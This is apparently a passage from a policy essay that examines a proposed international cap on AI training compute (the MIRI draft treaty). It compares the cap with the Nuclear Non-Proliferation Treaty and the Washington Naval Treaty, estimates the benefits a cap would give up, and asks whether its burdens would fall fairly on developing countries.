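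The negotiators of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty thought peaceful nuclear explosions valuable enough to deserve their own article, but the United States and the Soviet Union gave up on them after carrying out roughly 150. This history is a reason to be a bit sceptical of claims about how much useful technology an AI cap would rule out. However, the superpowers had good evidence from their own tests that the technology was worth little, whereas an AI cap would take effect before anyone had built the forbidden systems and found out what they could do.

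### Why AI is harder to divide

Several writers think AI resembles the peaceful nuclear explosive more than the reactor, because the same system is both useful and dangerous. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that AI lacks the hard lines between peaceful and military use that nuclear technology has. An AI system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what states do with AI than the technology itself, much as the Outer Space Treaty lets countries build rockets but forbids them to station nuclear weapons in orbit.

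They overstate the nuclear side of the contrast when they describe enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, as having no peaceful purpose. France has long reprocessed spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, and some research reactors have run on bomb-grade uranium. Their point about AI is stronger, because inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but nobody has a comparable measurement that separates a model's medical knowledge from its knowledge of poisons.

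AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to nuclear technology, and that most of its uses will probably be commercial. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is in weapons. A country that gave up nuclear technology entirely could still get energy from gas or wind, but without good AI it might fall behind in nearly every industry.

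The same article contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so having one at all matters most, while AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. A cap at almost any level would therefore take away some of AI's benefits but leave a country with many of them. AI Frontiers says that openly available models slightly behind the best may be good enough for most business and core military work, and uses this as an argument against trying to control chips. If so, a cap near the present frontier would also do less damage to ordinary business than the comparison with electricity suggests.

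Defenders of the nuclear comparison mostly don't deny these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons don't need the technologies to be alike. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states, examples of ambitious proposals that governments took seriously, and warnings about policies that failed. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

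This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support the claim that a treaty could copy the NPT's division between peaceful and military use. Scher and colleagues have a more direct answer. Countries can keep nuclear material and facilities as long as international inspectors can check what happens there, and the MIRI draft would treat AI chips similarly. It mostly allows countries to run old models but forbids them from training large new ones. Inspectors can check compliance with this rule more easily than they can check whether somebody is using a model for good or ill. But a boundary based on size will sometimes forbid harmless models and allow harmful ones.

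### What the MIRI draft leaves open

The draft gives members nothing as strong as the NPT's Article IV. Its preamble expresses a wish to preserve access to the benefits of AI, and Article VIII, alongside its research ban, encourages narrow work on drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

Existing models are the largest category of AI technology that a cap would still allow. People could keep using the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement begins, and factories could keep making chips to run them. But the Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth in approved uses. If inspectors couldn't be sure what a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch them off. A country might therefore be allowed to use an existing model but lack the computing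 power to offer it to everyone.

The technical staff can grant exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and anything else the Director-General considers safe. A project between the monitoring level and the cap could get a presumption of approval.

The definitions would be hard to apply to borderline cases. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. A spellchecker would fall far below the compute limits anyway, so the wording matters more for a large scientific model that its developer calls specialised but an inspector calls general.

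### Three test cases

**A drug-discovery model.** ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or 7% more than the draft allows. A similar model would need an exception, and would be a good candidate for one because the draft names both medical technology and drug discovery.

Inspectors would examine training data that might include trade secrets or patients' records. The draft requires safeguards against copying and disclosure, but a developer who refused access could lose permission to train. American and Chinese officials would also judge projects that competed with their countries' drug companies.

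Compute is a poor guide to danger in this field. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American firm, reported that they had reversed the scoring in a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity. In under six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. A compute cap would not have restricted this small, specialised program, but it could hold up a large, fairly harmless protein model.

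The draft would probably delay a drug-discovery model rather than rule it out. The delay could be long if a company needed new training methods as well as more computation, because a monitored run can use only approved techniques.

**A tutor in an under-served language.** Suppose a ministry of education wants an AI tutor for children who speak Hausa, a language of tens of millions of people in West Africa. The cheapest approach is to take an existing open-weight model and train it further on Hausa text and lessons. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation as

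FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. The draft's limits then allow the following amounts of text:

| Size of existing model | Text allowed without asking (10²² FLOP) | Text allowed with approval (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 208 billion tokens | 2.1 trillion tokens |
| 70 billion parameters | 24 billion tokens | 238 billion tokens |
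| 405 billion parameters | 4 billion tokens | 41 billion tokens |

Publicly available Hausa text probably amounts to a few billion tokens at most, so the ministry would run out of text before it reached the limit on computation. It could probably build a useful tutor without approval. With approval, it could even train a fairly large model from scratch. Meta's Llama 2 of 2023, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would fall within the range allowed with approval, since it took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule.

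The research ban could hurt this project more than the compute limits would. A model for a language with little text would benefit a lot from methods that learn more from less data, but those methods would also make general-purpose AI cheaper to train, so officials would probably monitor or prohibit work on them. Hausa speakers would then be limited to a tutor built with 2020s methods, while English speakers already had models trained on trillions of words. A decent tutor would still be a large benefit, and the draft leaves most of that benefit available.

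The third case is a **general research agent**, an AI system that can read the literature in any field, propose an experiment, write the software, analyse the results and try again. It could speed up research in medicine, energy and agriculture at the same time. It could also work on AI, and Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before systems exist that could automate AI research and lead rapidly to superintelligence.

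The exceptions offer little help here. A developer could ask the Director-General to declare the agent safe, but the agreement is meant to prevent general ability like this. Restricting the agent to chemistry after training would not reassure inspectors much, because somebody might remove the restriction.

People could keep using the research agents that existed when the agreement began, at least at first. Scher and colleagues warn that checking that an existing system isn't doing dangerous research is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. AI companies already monitor some users for attempts to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how many attempts they miss. If existing agents became good enough at AI research to worry the inspectors, the inspectors might have to restrict the agents' medical work too, because the same model would do both.

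The third premise is true of the research agent, partly true of the drug model and mostly false of the tutor. Specialised tools could do some of the research agent's work, but somebody has to choose each problem and build a tool for it. A general agent could also help with problems nobody had thought to build a tool for, so it is very hard to predict what a country would lose without one.

### Estimates of the lost benefit

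There are few numerical estimates of the benefits that a cap would give up, and the most developed one concerns superintelligence rather than the systems just above the cap. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, and compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

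His simplest calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The acceptable risk depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, giving people 60 years instead of 40, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Bostrom also assumes that death rates drop as soon as superintelligence arrives, although he notes elsewhere in the paper that new medicines need long trials. This assumption matters less, since the acceptable risk would still be about 95% with a twenty-year lag before the drop.

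This first calculation compares launching now with never launching, whereas most proposed caps are meant to be temporary. Bostrom therefore adds safety research, which reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people continue to die. If the risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay in years is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)),

where m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1 in 40) and m₁ is the later one (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. It produces these results:

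| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

The MIRI team proposes a halt of "potentially decades", which is longer than any of these delays. The best delay is short when safety research is fast, because the work is soon done. It is also short when research is very slow, because waiting adds little safety and more people die in the meantime.

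Bostrom finds that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer to launch superintelligence, because extra centuries of life are worth less to them, though a much better quality of life after the launch can reverse this. A medical breakthrough could justify an even longer delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, a 50-year delay might be reasonable, because most of them could expect to outlive it. Specialised AI might help produce such a breakthrough, so a cap with generous medical exceptions could do much less harm than a strict one. Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough and doubts that death rates would fall quickly without superintelligence.

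Bostrom's largest omission, which he makes on purpose, is future generations. Someone who counts the people who might live over the next million years will usually accept a much longer delay to reduce the chance of extinction, because extinction would prevent all of those lives. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that judging which timeline is best overall would require considering other important factors. His numbers are a reasonable estimate of what people alive today might lose under a long cap if superintelligence could do what he hopes, but they don't show that governments should reject a cap.

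A cap could do harm even if it only ruled out AI short of superintelligence. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If AI above the cap could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 620,000 more deaths. The 1% is invented, and nobody knows whether somewhat better AI would save more or fewer people, but even a small medical benefit would save many people worldwide.

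### Whether the forbidden systems would be usable

Some supporters of a cap would reject all of these estimates because, as Alex Sobel argued, a country loses little by giving up a system nobody could control. Scher and colleagues write that some countries might see a recklessly built superintelligence as beneficial when it would be destructive.

Whether a cap on superintelligence would rule out useful technology depends on how likely disaster is. If an uncontrolled system would almost certainly kill everyone, its medical abilities are irrelevant. That is roughly the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* inspired the MIRI draft. But supporters of a halt often say that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify one. That leaves a 90% chance that the system would not cause extinction, in which case it might bring enormous benefits. It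 can still be right to refuse that gamble, particularly on behalf of future generations, but anyone who argues from the 10% figure has to accept that a halt gives up something valuable.

The claim is much weaker for AI below superintelligence. People already use many models above the draft's cap for work and study, even though nobody has solved the control problem for superintelligence. The draft would let people keep those models but rule out the next few generations, which would be more capable and might still be safe enough to use.

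Supporters of a cap have a good reason to forbid this middle range as a safety margin, since nobody can tell in advance where it ends, but forbidding it also means losing its benefits.

Bostrom would pause development later. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system that is nearly ready to deploy, because they can study that system and use it to help with the research. He would move quickly to that point and then, in most of his scenarios, pause for months or a few years. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would stop developers long before they got there, so it would rule out this research as well as the benefits of the systems themselves.

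Bostrom's plan requires developers to stop at the right moment and keep control of a very capable system while they study it. The MIRI team doubts they could do either. If the team is right, the opportunity he describes would come too late to be safe. But if Bostrom is right, a low cap could delay a solution to the control problem, and countries would wait longer for everything that depends on it.

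## Whether the burden would be fairly shared

The fourth premise of the lock-out objection is that a freeze would burden some states unfairly. Whether this is true depends heavily on what "fair" means, and people who argue about treaties use at least four standards, often without saying which:

- Consent: every state that bears the burden has agreed to it.
- Same rule: the agreement permits and forbids the same things to every state.
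- Equal effect: the agreement leaves states in roughly equal positions, or at least costs them roughly the same.
- No worse off: each state does at least as well with the agreement as it would have done without it.

An agreement can meet some of these standards and fail others. A ban on building new houses applies the same rule to everybody, but people who already own one will mind it much less. A poor country might willingly sign a treaty that makes it slightly better off and its rich neighbour much better off. That treaty has the poor country's consent and leaves it no worse off, but its effects are very unequal.

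The equal-effect standard can also conflict with itself, because the state with the best technology may lose the most from a freeze and still be ahead afterwards.

### The NPT's two classes of state

The NPT openly fails the same-rule standard, because its cut-off date of 1 January 1967 lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to all other members. China qualified by testing a weapon about two years before the cut-off. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment. Article VIII of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, requires all five nuclear-weapon states to vote for any amendment, so each of them can stop a sixth state from gaining the same status.

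The cut-off date does have one merit. It fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to test a bomb to qualify.

The two classes would have disappeared if the five had disarmed. Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, notes in Asterisk that it has no timeline. The United States and the Soviet Union had nearly 40,000 nuclear weapons between them in 1968, and Robichaud writes that they were aiming 57,000 at each other when the Cold War ended. The world total has since fallen to roughly 12,000, which is still far from disarmament.

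Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, made the best-known case against this arrangement after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), he asked why nuclear deterrence should work for Western countries but not for India. He also pointed out that many states without nuclear weapons, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of Europe, could rely on an ally's arsenal, while most of Africa and southern Asia could not. India had proposed a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965 and a phased plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons in 1988, but the nuclear powers had shown little interest. Singh concluded that the parties to the NPT had made the inequality permanent by extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995. He said India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all countries, but nothing in between.

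Singh relies mainly on the same-rule standard. His point about allies is about equal effect, since giving up the bomb is a smaller sacrifice for a country that another country's bombs protect. He also appeals to consent, less convincingly. The 1996 test-ban treaty cannot take effect until India and 43 other named states ratify it, and Singh claimed that this clause imposed obligations on India against its will. The clause put pressure on India but gave it no legal duty, and India has never ratified the treaty.

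Some critics doubted that principle had much to do with the tests. According to a rebuttal in Himal, a South Asian magazine, India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved, and the tests contradicted its own doctrine that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the tests to a consensus among Indian leaders about security and a strong public desire for international recognition. India's motives were probably mixed, but its complaint could be correct even if it was self-interested.

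A better reply is that the treaty made most countries safer. Graham and Shaw (1998) wrote that the parties' 1995 decision was partly due to the view that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Thomas Graham had led the American effort at the 1995 conference. Robichaud recalls President Kennedy's warning in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Only nine have nuclear weapons today. Sweden and Australia considered building them and decided not to, and each presumably benefits from its neighbours' restraint. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a regional ban, which let each show the others that it wasn't seeking a bomb.

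This reply relies on the no-worse-off standard. It is strong for most members, although the NPT was only one reason nuclear weapons did not spread further. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence and thinks alliances, export controls and the threat of sanctions did much to limit the spread. The reply is weaker for India, which Singh described as the only country sandwiched between two nuclear powers, and for Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for security assurances and which Russia later invaded.

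It also doesn't explain why those five states in particular should be privileged. They got that status mostly because they already had the bomb and weren't going to give it up. France and China stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, even though it offered them the same privilege.

### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

Half a century earlier, five naval powers had written an unequal ranking into a treaty as a set of numbers. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty, limited each member's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers:

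| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The treaty set the same limits on individual ships for all signatories. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun wider than 16 inches. The limits on whole fleets differed by country, so they did not meet the same-rule standard.

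Japan's negotiators wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. Japanese planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 1.5 times the size of the defending one. At 70%, the American fleet would have been 1.43 times the size of Japan's, which they thought was too small to win. At 60%, it was 1.67 times the size. American codebreakers read Tokyo's telegrams during the conference and knew that Japan would settle for 60%. One of them revealed this in a book in 1931, causing an uproar in Japan.

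In return, Japan got Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam, so the United States could not build up strong bases near Japan. The freeze also covered Japanese islands, but it mostly helped Japan because Japan was already the strongest power in the area.

Japan probably did well by the no-worse-off standard. Its navy was taking about a third of the national budget in 1921, and the United States had the industry to outbuild it by far more than five to three. But many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and in talks in 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for all, which the other powers refused.

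The treaty was to last at least until 31 December 1936, and a member that wanted to end it then had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Time magazine reported that the whole world had long expected this. Under the treaty's terms, one member's notice ended the agreement for all five.

Japan gained formal equality by leaving the treaty but soon fell further behind. In 1940 the US Congress voted to expand the American navy by about 70%, which Japan could not match. Resentment of the ratio was only one reason Japan left, as the military had also become much more powerful in Japanese politics. The case still suggests that a government may leave an agreement that benefits it if the agreement ranks it below its rivals, which is a risk for an AI treaty that needs to last for decades.

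The naval powers were also fairly even-handed towards outsiders. Article XV let their shipyards build warships for non-members that were nearly as large as those the members could build for themselves, and the treaty didn't limit the total size of a non-member's fleet. Under the MIRI draft, a non-member that tried to buy AI chips of any quality could expect to be refused.

### One cap for everyone, with the old models left in place

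The MIRI draft comes much closer than the NPT to holding every member to the same rule. No member, including the United States and China, may train a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP. An equivalent nuclear treaty would have forbidden the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to build any more warheads. The draft allows exceptions for projects such as medical models, but any member can apply for one.

The draft lets owners keep using the 50 to 100 existing models that Scher and colleagues count above the cap. This is a form of grandfathering, although it exempts models rather than countries. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, so a university in Kenya with the necessary chips may use them on the same terms as a company in California. But the most capable closed models would stay with a few companies, mainly American.

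How long this advantage lasted would depend on the research ban. Suppose again that the best existing model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 500 times the cap. By the same formula as for outsiders, a new model trained at the cap would match it after 5.7 years if methods improved threefold a year, or after 2.7 years if they improved tenfold. If the research ban slowed the improvement to 1.1 times a year, matching it would take 65 years. With a compute cap alone, newcomers would therefore catch up with the grandfathered models fairly soon. The research ban would keep them behind, and if methods improved anyway, officials could lower the cap to restore the grandfathered models' lead.

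The old models would lose some of their value in other ways. Their knowledge stops at the date of training, and owners could do only limited further training to update them. But a model can look up recent facts, and a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Existing models would probably age more slowly under a freeze than they do now, because nobody could replace them with much better ones.

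The draft also gives leading developers a reason to hurry. It counts any model created before the agreement takes effect as an existing one, so a company that expected the treaty could finish one last very large training run and keep the result. In 1921, Japan similarly insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had just completed. The others agreed, but Article II of the naval treaty then allowed the United States to finish two more ships and Britain to build two new ones. An AI treaty could avoid this by setting a cut-off date that had already passed, as the NPT did.

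Negotiators could in theory remove the inequality by ordering owners to delete every model above the cap, much as the Washington treaty made its largest members scrap dozens of ships. But nobody can delete every copy of an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and deleting the closed models would take useful AI away from people in poor countries. Philosophers raise what they call the levelling-down objection to such changes, which is that it is odd to call a change an improvement when it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. The objection is weaker here because a country might be safer if its rivals no longer had a much stronger model.

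### Two seats and two sets of inspectors

The draft departs further from the same-rule standard by giving only the United States and China initial seats and vetoes on the Executive Council. Inspectors from both countries must also approve every medium-sized training run. A Brazilian company would therefore need permission from two foreign governments, while an American company would need permission from its own government and China's, and Brazil would have no say in the American company's run.

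The Council may invite other members to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but not to vote. Scher and colleagues expect it might later admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI development. Those criteria would favour the Netherlands or South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry, over a populous country such as Nigeria.

Scher and colleagues argue for starting small because an agreement without the two leading AI powers would fail, and because a Council with few members can change the rules quickly. Both reasons are sensible, but neither requires a Council of two. They say their Council emulates the NPT's board of governors, by which they mean the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That board has 35 members, and none of them has a veto.

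Legal scholars Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) propose more detailed tests of fairness for AI in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*. They ask how an arrangement allocates benefits, who bears its costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether it builds up the abilities of poorer countries. They base these tests on states' human-rights duties to cooperate and share the benefits of science. The MIRI draft does fairly well on costs, because Council members alone would fund the regular budget, but it does worst on giving countries a voice in setting standards.

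### Who has the chips

If countries mostly had to rely on existing models, the number of chips they owned would determine how many people could use those models at once. Chips would already be very unevenly distributed among countries when a freeze began.

Estimates of each country's computing power vary because companies don't publish full inventories. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. Its sample covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Effoduh and colleagues cite a lower estimate from 2024, that the two countries together had nearly half of the most advanced AI chips. They also report that Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. At a United Nations forum recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute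 Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), a UN official said that roughly 30 countries held most AI computing power. The moderator, Fabro Steibel, put Brazil's share at 0.2%, or about a thirteenth of what it would be if computing power were distributed by population.

An equal cap would partly offset this, because Brazil could manage the largest permitted training run and American companies couldn't use most of their advantage to train new models. Those companies would still have far more chips for running existing models.

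Countries with few chips could buy more if they joined. But if the Council set a tight limit on world production, one country could gain many chips only if others accepted fewer. A country that wanted its own factories would need the Council's permission to buy the equipment, while Taiwan, South Korea and the other current manufacturers would keep their factories, subject to monitoring.

Steibel said that Brazil didn't necessarily need its own computing power as long as it had access to some. Renting chips abroad would meet many needs, but the host country could cut off access, as the American government briefly did with two Anthropic models in 2026.

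The rule would limit new training equally for all countries, but it would preserve much of the present ranking, both in the best models and in the ability to run them. It is less clear whether the leading countries would bear their share of the burden. Scher and colleagues are right that the United States would give up its technological lead if that means the lead it could expect to gain from further progress, but it would keep a good part of the lead it already has.

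### Whether the leaders would be kicking away the ladder

The economist Ha-Joon Chang made a related complaint about trade in his 2002 book *Kicking Away the Ladder*. He took the phrase from Friedrich List, a German economist who in 1841 accused Britain of using tariffs to build up its industries and then preaching free trade to others. Chang found that Britain's tariffs on manufactured imports averaged around 50% in 1820, and that American tariffs stayed at about 40% to 50% for much of the following century. Several rich countries had also been slow to protect foreign patents. Once rich, they used trade agreements and loan conditions to discourage poorer countries from using the same policies.

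Chang's history is better supported than his conclusion. The economic historian Douglas Irwin objected that tariffs may not have helped the United States much, and that it may have grown rich for other reasons, such as its large domestic market and openness to immigrants. If so, poor countries lost less by giving up tariffs than Chang thought.

Part of the argument applies well to AI. American and Chinese companies trained large models without any cap, and their governments would then lead a coalition that stopped others from doing so. Latecomers would also lose the cheapest way to catch up. Effoduh and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending only about $6 million to train a leading model, when Meta's Llama 3 had reportedly cost about $80 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The company used better methods and far fewer chips,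 which suggested that other latecomers could do the same. The MIRI draft would stop them, because DeepSeek's model took about three times the permitted compute and the draft's research ban covers the sort of methods that made the model cheap.

The comparison does not hold for what the leaders give up. Chang's rich countries no longer had much need for tariffs when they discouraged them elsewhere. AI companies in the United States and China are spending enormous sums on larger models and badly want to continue. The cap would stop them too, although their countries could keep the capability they already have.

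Countries may also be able to benefit from AI without building it. Many countries got rich with the help of electricity and computers that foreigners had invented. List and Chang would answer that a country that only imports advanced products never learns to make them. This might be true of AI, in which case the research ban would do more lasting harm than the cap. But supporters of a freeze think an uncontrolled AI system might kill everybody, even in distant countries, which a nineteenth-century American tariff could not have done.

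### Countries that bear the risk without building AI

Supporters' best argument on fairness is that countries that don't develop AI never agreed to take its risks. Finke describes the major risks as falling on all of humanity, not only on the states that develop AI. If superintelligence could kill everyone, people in Ghana would die along with people in California. A requirement of consent therefore counts against unrestricted development as well as against a cap imposed on countries that didn't agree to it.

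Poor countries may also have less to lose financially from a cap. Effoduh and colleagues cite a projection that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which only about $1.7 trillion would go to developing countries other than China. These countries have roughly two thirds of the world's people and would get about 11% of the gain, but they would bear the full force of a disaster if one happened.

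To see how this affects the no-worse-off standard, suppose AI development has a probability p of ending in disaster. Let G be what a country gains if development goes well and D what it loses if it goes badly. If a cap removes both the gain and the risk, the country is no worse off under the cap when

p × D ≥ (1 − p) × G.

It therefore benefits if its possible gain, as a share of its possible loss, is below p ÷ (1 − p):

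| Chance of disaster | Largest gain at which the country is no worse off under a cap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% of the possible loss |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

At a 10% risk, a country that expects to gain 5% of what it could lose is better off with the cap, but one that expects to gain 50% is worse off. The cap would make sense for the second country only if the risk were at least a third. On this reasoning, the leading AI countries should object to a cap more than countries with hardly any AI.

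The main doubt is about G. Money is a poor measure of it, because an extra thousand dollars helps a poor family much more than a rich one. If AI soon produced cheap diagnosis for villages without a doctor, a poor country might gain more per person than a rich one. A temporary cap would only delay these gains, which makes the cap easier to accept. But somebody might break a real cap, so some risk would remain, and this makes the bargain worse for everyone.

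Supporters can add that the gap between countries may widen without a cap. At the forum, Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecommunications regulator, called the barriers to computing power compounding and self-perpetuating, because investment goes to places that already have it. Suppose a leader has 100 times as many chips as a latecomer. If the leader's stock doubles every year and the latecomer's grows by 50%, the leader will have about 1,800 times as many after ten years. Preserving today's ratio would then help the latecomer. If the latecomer's stock instead multiplied by 2.5 each year, the ratio would fall to about 11, and a freeze would deny the latecomer most of its progress.

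Without a freeze, the gap in chips between countries will probably grow, because more than $250 billion of private money went into AI in 2024, mostly in the United States and China. But the gap in usable AI might shrink, because companies keep releasing good models for anyone to download and China is not far behind the United States. A country that cares mainly about using AI therefore has more reason to object to a freeze than one that wants as many chips as its rivals.

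The no-worse-off standard also has a serious weakness because it requires very little of powerful countries. A treaty that made the United States vastly safer and richer and Ghana slightly better off would pass. Much of the danger also comes from companies in the two countries that would run the Council. An African government could reasonably ask why it should give up anything to be protected from a risk that others created.

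### Which standard each side uses

The main arguments rely on different standards, so a good point on one side often leaves the other side's point untouched:

| Argument | Who makes it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Five states may keep weapons that others may not have | India | Same rule |
| Most states are safer because their neighbours have no bomb | Defenders of the NPT | No worse off |
| Japan should have the same naval limit as the United States | Japan in 1934 | Same rule |
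| An AI cap would bind the United States and China too | Supporters of a cap | Same rule |
| The leaders would keep their models, chips and factories | Critics of a cap | Equal effect |
| A cap would restrict states that never agreed to it | Critics of a cap | Consent |
| AI companies endanger people who never agreed to it | Supporters of a cap | Consent |
| Every country is safer if nobody builds superintelligence | Supporters of a cap | No worse off |

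The MIRI draft would have unequal effects, as critics say, but supporters are right that this doesn't settle whether poorer countries should want it. Someone who thinks the danger is large can accept a good deal of inequality to avoid it, but a person who puts the risk at 1% has much less reason to, and will mainly see a treaty that lets the leaders keep their best models.

Some of the inequality is unnecessary for safety, though. Governments could hardly take back the open models, but they could choose an earlier cut-off date for the closed ones. They could also give other countries a real vote on the Council without raising the cap. Scher and colleagues leave the Council's membership to negotiation, but their rules would give every new member a veto, so a larger Council would find it harder to agree on lifting the freeze.

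## What other states have asked for and what a treaty could offer

Supporters and critics of a cap on AI capability both tend to speak for countries that have little AI of their own. Those countries' governments could speak for themselves in 2026 at a summit in New Delhi, a United Nations meeting in Geneva and the General Assembly in New York. They mostly asked for more access to AI and more say over its rules. The main statements from these meetings contain no objection to a cap and no request for one.

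This is only weak evidence that these governments would accept a cap. Only researchers and campaigners have written full treaty drafts so far, so no government has had to respond to a formal offer. The MIRI draft would also make it hard to give these governments some of what they asked for.

### Access and a voice

India hosted the AI Impact Summit (2026) in February. The endorsers of its declaration include 87 countries, among them the United States, China, Russia and India, though only twelve are African. They recognised the importance of affordable access to the resources all countries need to "develop, adopt and deploy AI". To that end, they took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and similar schemes for science, training and trustworthy software. All are voluntary, which helps explain how so many rivals could endorse the same text. The passage on security relies on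 voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and suitable policies, and does not limit what anyone may build.

A cap would mainly affect AI development. Countries could still adopt and deploy existing AI, and most of the 87 have probably never trained a model as large as the MIRI draft would allow.

In July the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, addressed the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) treats AI above all as a development issue. The South Centre asked for national control over the use of each country's data, a Global Fund on AI to help pay for infrastructure, and compulsory sharing of technology. It wanted developing countries to have an equal voice, including in setting safety standards, and national rules to work together without being uniform,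 so that each country would keep "policy space".

The demand for policy space comes closest to the lock-out objection, since a worldwide cap is meant to apply equally to every country. Compulsory technology transfer would cause more practical trouble, because a poor country would particularly want methods that make AI cheaper to train, and the MIRI draft's research ban would stop members from sharing them. But the South Centre was complaining about exclusion that already exists, and would have nearly the same complaint without a cap.

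Some groups from developing countries do want prohibitions. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that two networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement calling for a global moratorium on the sale and use of AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. They also asked for a public computing facility, with a central hub coordinating research centres that scientists from developing countries could use. They wanted cooperation to follow the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate negotiations, under which all countries share responsibility but rich ones bear more of it.

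A moratorium on uses differs from a cap on compute because it could ban a small face-recognition program that falls under the cap and allow a very large general-purpose model that exceeds it. Still, these groups see no contradiction in wanting both more AI for poor countries and a worldwide ban on some uses of it.

One offer is unlikely to satisfy every state. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) sort developing countries into four types. Most African Union members put development first. The South-East Asian bloc ASEAN balances between outside sets of rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to shape technology and rules for themselves, while Pacific and Caribbean states rely heavily on regional and international bodies. Cai and Guan doubt that these countries will soon form a united third force, and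 expect looser cooperation on matters such as affordable computing power. A fund might win over the states that put development first but do little to persuade India, which rejected the NPT as unequal.

### China's claim to equal development

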